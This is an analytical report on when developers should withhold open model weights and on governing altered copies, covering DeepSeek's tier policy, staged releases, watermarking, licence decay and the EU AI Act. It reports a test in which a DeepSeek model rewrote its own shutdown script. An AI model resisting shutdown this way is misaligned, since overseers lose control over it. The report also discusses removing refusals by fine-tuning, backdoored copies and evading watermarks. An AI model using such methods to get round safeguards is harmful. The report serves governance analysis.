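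The promises also depend on who runs Nvidia. Huang, the company's main advocate of open models, left on 12 November, which raised doubts about whether his successor would continue the policy, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and he returned on 1 December. The purchase still needed regulatory clearance on 4 December, and the companies expected to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until the purchase closes, Hugging Face sets its own rules for the models it hosts.

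## When should a company hold the weights back?

A company should hold the weights back as long as a modified copy could do serious harm that people can't already do with existing models, and defenders need more time or have no good defence. Several companies have written rules on who must approve a release and what they must test first, but each company still decides how much danger is too much.

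### Two delays at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

OpenAI used the time to gather evidence. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version about half the size that was already public. The small difference was one reason OpenAI decided to release the full model, and it had found no strong evidence of misuse by then.

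The delay did not stop others from building the model. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full version, which they said took about $50,000 of cloud computing. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and GPT-2 looks harmless next to later models. Its release therefore shows how a staged release works, but it is a poor test of whether staging prevents harm.

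OpenAI had published small versions of GPT-2 and watched what people did with them, but it tried to find out what people could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a release planned for the following week so that the company could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, along with the results of its attempt to make a copy as dangerous as possible.

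### DeepSeek's three tiers

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the company's strongest models would be open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December, makes that promise conditional. DeepSeek says it is still committed to open weights, and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not announced the closure of any particular model.

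The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control includes a model that copies or improves itself without permission. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, then assigns it a tier:

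| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
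| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, a written internal record of it, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company takes precautions. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company rates each area separately because a model with mediocre overall scores can still be among the best at one dangerous task. Reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest conditions.

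DeepSeek approves online access and downloads separately, so it could offer a model on its website and through its API while keeping the weights private. If it finds the risk of publishing the weights unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek also tests every model it is considering releasing for download in all four areas without the filters used in its online service. This matters because anyone who downloads the weights may be running the model without the provider's safeguards. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with those safeguards on and in 40% with them off.

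Turning off the service's filters does not remove the refusals trained into the model's weights, but an attacker would remove them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes DeepSeek's tests as reflecting how downstream users could run the model. This is true of a business that downloads the model and installs it unchanged. To cover a capable attacker, DeepSeek would have to test a copy that its own staff had tampered with, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

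The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to. This distinction is useful for an online service but much less reassuring for published weights, because fine-tuning can cheaply change a model's tendencies while leaving its abilities intact.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

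DeepSeek sets no numerical limits. It bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Its staff therefore decide which tests to run, whether a model has "matched" a rival, and how large a safety margin is enough. For L2 models, they must consider a phased release but don't have to carry one out.

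DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them. This should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester, but both teams still answer to the same executives.

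Another weakness of the tiers is that a model's tier depends on which other models are already open. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is slightly better at hacking than any open one. The model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Alibaba publishes a better one the next week, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it unchanged after a standard assessment. This makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, but the only careful review may happen at whichever company publishes first, and that company may have no such policy.

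The upper boundary also moves, because a more dangerous model can count as L2 when the best closed models improve. The red-line analysis is supposed to catch this, since it measures the model against an outcome rather than a competitor. How strict the policy is therefore depends on how strict that analysis is.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which the company has since revised, based its thresholds on outcomes from the start. Meta listed specific catastrophes, such as a fully automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network, and assessed how much a model would help someone cause them. It would not release a model that helped substantially, and it would stop developing one that uniquely made the catastrophe possible. This kind of threshold doesn't change when competitors' models improve. But it is harder to apply than a comparison between models, because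 testers can rank two models on the same exercises more easily than they can show that a real attack would succeed only with the model's help.

### How GLM-5.3 reached the public

Z.ai opened access to GLM-5.3 in steps during August 2026. It gave access to vetted security partners first, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.ai, so the company is describing its own release as a good example.

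Having security companies look for flaws before the weights are released is a good order, because the developer still controls access and can change its plans if they find something alarming. GLM-5.3's two-week delay followed this order, but it did not keep the model from later turning Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Staging a release helps only to the extent that the security companies look in the right places and the developer is prepared to act on what they find. Announcing the release date in advance, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, makes it awkward for a developer to act on those findings.

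Vetted access works better when partners use the model on the developer's servers than when they download it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Tse and colleagues include "controlled download for approved users" among the options that keep many of the benefits of openness, and it may suit a model whose leak would be tolerable. If a leak would be dangerous, the developer has to trust every approved user to keep the weights secret.

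A staged release also gives developers time to change the model, which can make earlier tests out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the later training, the tools the model can use or the company's release plan. Mistral's three weeks of extra training between the preview of Large 4 and the publication of its weights would be a reason to retest.

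### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues propose four things to consider when setting a danger threshold for an open model:

- **Deployment environment.** This means where and how people will run the model. With open weights it could be a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist's spare computer, and the developer has no say in which.
- **Threat source.** People who might cause harm range from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers with a single server and professional teams, to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
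- **Enabling capability.** Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. The abilities that matter most are those without which an attack would fail.
- **Societal resilience.** A society that patches its software quickly, or checks orders for synthetic DNA, can absorb more misuse. Open weights can add to resilience by giving defenders a model to work with.

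A model crosses the threshold for holding back the weights when the danger from the environment, the people and the capability exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh all four factors together but don't offer a formula.

A closed developer can admit some kinds of user and exclude others, whereas publishing the weights admits them all at once.

Tse and colleagues conclude from this that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for an attack, and a closed service blocks 900 of them. If 20% of the other 100 succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. With open weights nobody is blocked, so a success rate of only 2% would lead to the same 20 attacks.

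How much lower the threshold should be for open models depends on how well closed services block misuse. If the service blocked only 500 people, there would be 100 successful attacks, and an open model would match that with a success rate of 10%. The threshold for open models should then be half the threshold for closed ones, rather than a tenth. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the higher threshold for closed models assumes their developers run them well. The calculation also leaves out attacks that defenders prevent by using the open model, which could offset part of the difference in hacking but probably very little of it in biology.

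The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone deliberately makes a copy more harmful, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A model in the red zone has crossed a red line, so the developer suspends its release.

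Once a yellow-zone model's weights are public, most of the protection left is in the weights themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report how uncertain they are about the remaining risk.

They leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse because they see no substantial evidence for including it. DeepSeek does include it, and the shutdown tests give that choice some support. If a provider's filters cut the behaviour from 40% to 12%, people who run the model without filters will see it more often. This is only one test result, and rewriting a script in a test harms nobody, but it is a reason to investigate the risk further.

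### Applying it to one model

Suppose a company has trained a 400-billion-parameter model that is good at hacking and mediocre at biology. Its staff give the model 20 attempts at a simulated company network, and the intact model completes the attack once. They remove its refusals, train it on hacking exercises and try again, and now it succeeds eight times. The strongest open model, after the same treatment, succeeds three times, and the best closed model 14 times. (All the figures are invented.)

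The number to use for enabling capability is eight. The threat source includes everyone, because one professional team could do the extra training and share the retrained model. The company can't control the deployment environment. As for resilience, security teams have had closed models this skilled for some months, so the big software makers have fixed many of the flaws such a model would find. But many hospitals and small firms haven't installed the fixes.

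That probably puts the model in the yellow zone for hacking. It may be green for biology, but the same file contains both abilities, so the company has to treat the whole release as yellow. It could offer the model through an API with checks on customers, and give vetted security firms two months to use it to find flaws. If the firms found serious flaws in hospital software that would take until spring to fix, the company should hold the weights back until then. If another developer had meanwhile published a model that succeeded nine times in 20, waiting would achieve little.

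Another careful reviewer could call the model red by giving more weight to the hospitals, or green by giving more weight to how much defenders could do with it. The framework is useful because it requires reviewers to explain where they disagree, but it can't resolve the disagreement.

Under DeepSeek's policy, the model would be L2 for hacking and L1 for biology if the testers compared modified copies. Suppose they only switched off the outside filters, and the new model, with its refusals intact, succeeded once in 20 attempts. If the strongest open model, as published, refused less often and succeeded twice in 20, the new model would look weaker because of its good refusal training. The more dangerous model could then be rated L1 and skip the red-line analysis.

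### A rival will publish anyway

The usual objection to holding weights back is that it only gives the market to competitors. GPT-2 seems to support this, since outsiders reproduced it within six months. DeepSeek would face the same problem if it withheld its weights. Inc. Russia points out that customers who need to keep data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

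The objection that a rival will publish anyway holds for any model weaker than the best open one, and DeepSeek's L1 tier reflects that. It is much less convincing for the leading developer. Reproducing GPT-2 cost $50,000, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model today, so the rival would have to be one of a handful of companies. If three of them each have a dangerous model ready and each publishes because it expects the others to, their own decisions make that expectation correct.

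Even if a rival later releases a similar model, holding the weights back can give software makers time to fix flaws. A short delay does little against biological threats, so a company that holds weights back for that reason needs better grounds for expecting a long delay.

Companies do sometimes accept delays to make their models safer. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. But Anthropic sells access to closed models and can keep earning money from its existing ones during a delay. A developer that depends on people downloading and talking about its latest model has more to lose from waiting.

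### Vague thresholds and private checks

Critics who call these policies vague have a point, because a company that never says what test result would stop a release can always decide that its result was good enough. But numerical limits also have problems, since tests go out of date within months and a company can train a model to do badly on one published test while it remains dangerous in other ways.

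Before each release, a company could write down which tests it will run and what result would make it delay the release. It could choose new tests for the next model. Experts would still use their judgement, but they couldn't adjust the standard after seeing the scores. This matters most for DeepSeek's L3 models, where the decision depends entirely on whether the committee finds the safety margin "sufficient".

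DeepSeek does not need anyone outside the company to agree, either. It records the margin internally and has not committed to publishing the analysis. Outsiders also have little evidence of its past practice. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* reported in September 2025 that the company had run such evaluations, but the information came from an unnamed source. Other Chinese developers have also published little about their safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the 857 may be small models or minor variants that need little testing, so the figure is weaker evidence about the strongest models.

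DeepSeek has promised that its future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. Researchers can then download the model and check that statement more thoroughly than they could with a closed model. They will be too late to prevent that release, but a company caught making a false statement would find its next release harder to defend.

The better time for an outside check is between the launch of the API and the publication of the weights. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in that period, but with only four days left before publication. A company that gave them two months and a copy of the weights to tamper with would have much stronger evidence for its decision to publish or hold back. 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and outside testers can't remove that conflict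 unless somebody is required to heed their findings. Whether the law should require this is a separate question.

### Who gains from withholding

A company that withholds weights for safety may also profit from it. If DeepSeek keeps its best model on its own servers, businesses that want to use the model must pay DeepSeek, send it their data and accept its terms. Inc. Russia expects this to make corporate customers more dependent on the company's cloud. Researchers could no longer examine the models they most need to understand, and countries without a leading developer would have to rely on one abroad.

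This is a serious drawback, and vetted access only partly reduces it. Someone has to choose who gets access, and large American and Chinese security firms will find it easier to qualify than a university in Nairobi or a two-person consultancy. A company could let an independent body choose, or reserve places for academics and small organisations, but the people left out would still have no way to appeal.

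Withholding weights has a smaller downside if it is rare and temporary. DeepSeek's policy would still let it release most models under the permissive MIT licence, and only those near the frontier in a dangerous area would face a serious hurdle. The policy's tiers also move, so a model withheld at L3 will become L1 once somebody publishes a stronger one. By then customers may have little use for it. A company that wanted to show that safety was its real reason for withholding a model could therefore say at the start what would let it publish sooner, such as a fix for a particular class of software flaw or a test result from an outside institute.

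## What can still be done after the weights are public?

Nobody can recall published weights, but hosting platforms can slow the spread of dangerous copies, and firms that run a model can protect their own systems. These measures hardly affect someone who already has a copy and intends harm. The best defences against that person work whichever model they use.

### What a hosting platform can do

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a text model that imitated users of /pol/, a message board known for hateful and extremist posts. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on millions of posts from the board. He had a bot post the model's writing there without saying what it was, and he also put the weights on Hugging Face. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done. Hugging Face first restricted who could download the model, then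 disabled access altogether.

Disabling access kept casual visitors from trying the model. But anyone who knew how to fine-tune a model could have made a similar one, since GPT-J and the collection of posts were public. Removal works better when a model is hard to remake and few people have copies.

When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking for it to be gated or made private, or disabling access, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Its *Moderation* page says that reporting a model opens a public discussion. The discussion makes the company's decisions easier to follow, but it may also draw attention to a harmful file.

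Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Before uploading a file, users must try to reduce the risk that somebody will use it to generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts. It also bans non-consensual sexual content, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

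It is less clear how that last rule applies to a model that could produce such content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes models that people had used to make non-consensual pornography, all of which came from Civitai, another sharing site. Civitai banned the models under pressure from payment processors but gave uploaders a short time before removing them, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them to Hugging Face. A model of a real person isn't itself a sexual image, and the duty to reduce risk before uploading, as ConductAtlas describes it, concerns child abuse and terrorism. Hugging Face allows itself to judge new kinds of risk case by case, though, so it could remove these models without a new rule.

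Banning a model from one platform achieves little if another accepts the same files, and advance notice gives people time to copy them. Users put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on Hugging Face after Runway's copy disappeared. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement to make the old version obsolete sooner. A replacement should work for people who simply want a good model.

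### Tracing a copy to its parent

A platform can find an exact re-upload by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so platforms need other methods to recognise modified copies.

The simplest way to learn which model another was built from is to ask the uploader, and Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from. If they leave this out or lie, an investigator who has both files can compare the weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Other methods compare the internal representations that two models form from the same text. A close match shows that the models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses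 that question within model families.

Developers can also prepare for tracing by adding a watermark before release. They can shift selected weights very slightly in a secret pattern and later check suspect files for it. They can also mark the text the model writes. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into halves, and the model favours one of them. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured half, while a watermarked one might contain 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

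A closed developer can apply this rule in the software that runs the model, where users can't switch it off, but anyone with the weights can run the model without that software. The developer could instead train the model to favour the chosen tokens by itself, but further training can weaken that tendency. If fine-tuning cut the count from 140 to 110, the count would be weak evidence, because chance alone produces one at least that high about 9% of the time.

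Common modifications also weaken watermarks in the weights. Suppose a watermark raises one weight from 0.412 to 0.414 (invented numbers). Fine-tuning could easily change that weight by more than 0.002. Merging combines two models, often by averaging their weights, which would halve the difference if the other model were an unmarked copy. Compression shrinks a model by rounding its weights, and rounding to the nearest 0.05 would turn both values into 0.40. A developer can spread the watermark over many weights so that some of it survives, but each modification tends to weaken it further. Comparing models directly also becomes harder, since heavy fine-tuning makes a model less like its parent and a merged model resembles several parents at once.

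Tse and colleagues say that watermarks and fingerprints are harder to sustain in open models than in closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute thinks people can get around such methods with some effort, but that they are still useful, just as fingerprints help criminal investigations even though careful criminals wear gloves. It expects the main obstacle to be building the methods into the platforms that distribute models.

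Tracing doesn't show how people use a private copy, so Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signs of misuse by monitoring altered versions on public platforms and studying how people abuse similar closed models. They accept that much of it would still go unseen.

### How use restrictions get lost

Many developers use the licence or the model's page to forbid certain uses of their models, such as surveillance or writing malware. When somebody modifies a model and uploads the result, the new version usually keeps the original's abilities, but it includes the rules only if the uploader copies them.

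Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly the rules disappear. They collected data on 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million parent-child links from what uploaders had written. They then followed 133,812 models descended, by up to ten steps, from 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. A program searched each licence for restrictions. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged contained restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that did.

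The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps, which means that 41% of the remaining restrictions disappear at each step and 88% over four steps. Xu and colleagues also checked whether public information was enough to tell which rules applied to a model. It was enough for only 38% of models one step from the original. That share was sometimes above half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the point beyond which at least 80% of descendants have missing or ambiguous terms.

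The problem starts earlier than that name suggests, because most models already lacked a clear answer after one round of modification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also found that models modified two or more times accounted for only 7% of downloads. A platform trying to improve this should therefore start with the first modified copy.

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face enforced different rules on models with missing terms. The first rule required each of these models to adopt the terms of an ancestor. It did not move the horizon until the platform enforced it on at least half of them. Many of the models have no ancestor with clear terms to copy. A second rule also required the models to declare terms, and treated them as restricted if they had nothing to inherit. Enforcing it on three-quarters of the models moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though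 the results varied widely. This default gives a model a clear status, but it could be the wrong one, since some of these models may never have had restrictions.

Ordinary software seems to keep more of its licence conditions when others build on it. Xu and colleagues studied packages on PyPI, the main library of Python software, that depend directly or indirectly on packages with strict sharing conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strictness of their licences fell from 1 to 0.42 within two steps of dependency, then roughly levelled off. Programs name the packages they use, so a reader can look up the original licences. The comparison is loose, because the researchers measured how strict the software licences were, not whether they banned harmful uses.

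A licence label can also be wrong. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training data to models and applications. In 91,067 of them (39%), the source's terms were unknown but the final product had a definite licence label, so anyone who checked only that label would think the terms were settled.

Some rules, such as OpenAI's separate usage policy for gpt-oss, may never have applied. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, the model's licence, grants rights too broad to allow limits on use, and so often overrides such a policy. Meta avoids this conflict by writing use restrictions into the custom licences of its Llama models.

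When a model is re-uploaded without its licence, the loss most affects people who would have obeyed the terms, since criminals will ignore them either way. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects private companies to comply with such policies because of the legal risk, even though it is uncertain how far developers can enforce them. But a company can't comply with terms that are missing from the copy it downloaded.

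### Advice for firms that run open models

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for firms that run open models on their own machines. The two companies warn that these firms may have to supply the safety and security controls that a closed model's provider would handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

Under the guidance, firms should establish where a file came from before they test how it behaves. The developer calculates the file's hash and signs that hash with a secret key. The firm recalculates the hash from the file it received and uses the developer's public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a weight since the developer signed the hash. If a model has no signature, the firm should record its integrity as an open risk.

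Testing a model's behaviour cannot replace this check. Researchers have planted hidden malicious behaviour in altered copies of open models, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes early work on a scanner to detect it.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the developer trained it safely. A fine-tuned version needs a new signature from whoever made it, so a firm that downloads that version also has to decide whether to trust its maker.

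Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that firms running an open model use several layers of control, including filters on requests and answers, limits on access, and human oversight. A bank that uses such a model to serve customers could block requests for other people's account details and have an employee approve any transfer the model proposes. Firms can update these controls faster than a developer can retrain a model and distribute new weights. Microsoft and Nvidia also advise firms to watch for new variants of the model and newly reported weaknesses.

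On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other companies to find weaknesses in a model, reduce them through further training and measure the effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the list of risks in the guidance is also part of a public safety ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The ranking tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything.

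This is sound advice for a bank with a security team, but a small clinic may have nobody to check signatures or maintain filters. The clinic would often be safer paying a hosting company to do both, despite the loss of privacy.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some defences make an attack harder even if the attacker has a capable model with no safeguards. For example, someone trying to build a dangerous virus may need to order synthetic DNA. Whichever model, if any, helped plan the order, the supplier can compare it with known sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

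Screening's effectiveness depends heavily on how many suppliers take part. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of suppliers screen their orders and each catches 95% of dangerous ones. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail about 86% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could always get the order filled. Persuading or requiring the last 10% to take part would therefore do more than making the other suppliers' checks slightly more accurate. The overall benefit is hard to measure, because suppliers can count the orders they refuse but not the dangerous ones they miss or the attackers who never place an order.

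The main defence against hacking is to fix flaws sooner. If a company installs a security fix across its servers at a steady pace over 60 days, and attackers take three days to turn the published fix into a working attack, each server is exposed for an average of 27 days. If the company finishes in ten days, the average falls to about two and a half. Attackers can use the same open models to work faster, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox's fixes, so the company has to keep getting quicker to keep its exposure from growing. "We're going to be doing this forever," security staff say in Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026).

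Some equipment, such as a hospital scanner whose maker must approve every change, can't be updated quickly. Its owner can still disconnect it from the internet and from most of the internal network, so an attacker who breaks into an office computer can't reach it.

Gomes also proposes that data centres keep verifiable logs of training runs and limit the computing power available to jobs without logs. This could make it harder to retrain the largest open models, since retraining them might take thousands of chip-hours. But the attack on the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* took only about 34 chip-hours, and a limit low enough to stop it would also restrict a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. Such limits would do even less to stop methods that remove refusals without training.

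## Who is responsible when others have altered the model?

Anyone who uses an altered model to hurt somebody is responsible for the harm, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay damages. Current law places much lighter obligations on the people and companies who made the harm possible. European rules put most duties on whoever publishes the model, and American state laws cover only developers of the largest models. Neither holds a company responsible for a model solely because the company funded it.

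### One model and five parties

Suppose a chip company, A, gives money and computing power to a community group, B. B trains a language model, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and publishes the weights for free on a hosting platform, C. A hobbyist, D, removes the refusals and uploads the altered copy to the same platform. E downloads D's copy and uses it to break into a clinic's network. E deletes the clinic's records and the family photographs on a nurse's own laptop. A patient suffers lasting injury because her doctors can't see her test results.

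E is to blame for the attack whatever the others did. How much blame the others share depends on what they could foresee and prevent.

A developer has the last chance to keep a model's weights private and can foresee that someone might remove its refusals, so it should test a copy without refusals before publishing. If that copy is no better at hacking than models anyone can already download, the developer has acted reasonably, even if someone later uses its model for hacking. If the copy is much better, or if the developer never runs the test, the developer shares the blame.

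A had less control over the release but more money. Özcan and colleagues group funders with developers as "Builders & Enablers" because they provide the capital and infrastructure behind a model. A's obligations should depend on how much it supplied. A company that makes a small grant can't supervise the training, but one that lends most of the chips can require a test and pay for it.

D may only have wanted a model that writes violent fiction. But by publishing the copy, D gave it to strangers, some of whom could not have removed the refusals themselves. A fair division of duties might look like this:

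| Party | Before release | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A, the funder | Make its support conditional on a worst-case test, and pay for the test | Pay for B's investigation, and warn other projects it funds |
| B, the developer | Test a modified copy, and hold the weights back if the result is bad | Warn users, help investigators and change the next model |
| C, the platform | Set rules for altered models and let people report them | Remove D's copy and keep records of who uploaded it |
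| D, the modifier | Keep the altered copy private, or find out what it can do before sharing it | Withdraw the copy and explain the changes to investigators |
| E, the attacker | Obey the ordinary law against breaking into computers | Compensate the victims and face prosecution |

The law turns only some of these into duties.

### Who counts as a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to several arrangements. If one organisation develops a model and uploads it to another's site, the developer is the provider and the host is not. If an organisation has another build a model and then publishes it, the organisation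 that commissioned the model is the provider. When a consortium has several organisations build a model for it, the coordinator is usually the provider.

A therefore has no provider duties if it only funds B. This makes the Act easy to apply, but it also lets a company fund most of a model, benefit from its popularity and leave the legal duties to a group with far fewer resources.

The Act might not cover B either. It applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free of charge, and a group of volunteers could argue that its release was not commercial. The Commission wants authorities to judge such cases one by one. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

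Moving abroad would not help B, because the Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market. B could instead state clearly that nobody may distribute or use the model in the EU. A company that built the model into a product sold there would then become the provider.

### The exemption for open-source models

A provider must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to businesses that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it has no base there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from all three duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, because the weights reveal little about either.

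The exemption does not require B to publish its training data or code, so an open-weight model can count as open source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The licence matters more. It must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, B would lose the exemption if it allowed only research use, required companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence, charged for commercial use, or offered the model only on its own website and showed advertisements there. B may sell optional technical support. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

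The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Suppose B's model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is

6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

B is under the limit and keeps the exemption. With 20 trillion tokens, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ and lose the exemption. The total also includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data, so B could exceed the limit without a longer main training run.

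A large company's open model can also fall below the limit. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, though this rough estimate may omit some computing that counts toward the limit. The Commission can still designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. It needs that power because training compute poorly predicts how much a model helps with a particular dangerous task.

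### What the Code of Practice adds

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If that argument fails, the provider must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write down how they will assess risks and decide which are acceptable. They examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission expects companies that don't sign to show that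 they comply another way, and may ask them for more information.

Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model, because a developer can't monitor a published model closely. Signatories also agree to make safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. No known refusal training meets that standard once the weights are public. A developer who takes the commitment seriously would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even after somebody like D has altered it.

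Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market. B could respond by deleting its file and asking C to remove the copies, but E would still have his copy. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

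### Why D is probably not a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

For B's model, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose D fine-tunes it on 305 million tokens, the number researchers used to attack the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. That takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, and D would need roughly 11,000 times as many to reach the threshold. Methods that remove refusals without training take even fewer operations.

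If D can't find out or estimate how much computing B used, a fixed limit applies instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. D is far below both. Even a modifier who exceeded the limit would have to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. In that case, the modifier would take on the full set of safety duties.

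The Commission chose a high threshold so that thousands of small businesses could adapt models without hiring lawyers. It concedes that few modifications currently reach that threshold. The rule makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, since a company that trains a model on information about its own products hasn't created a new danger.

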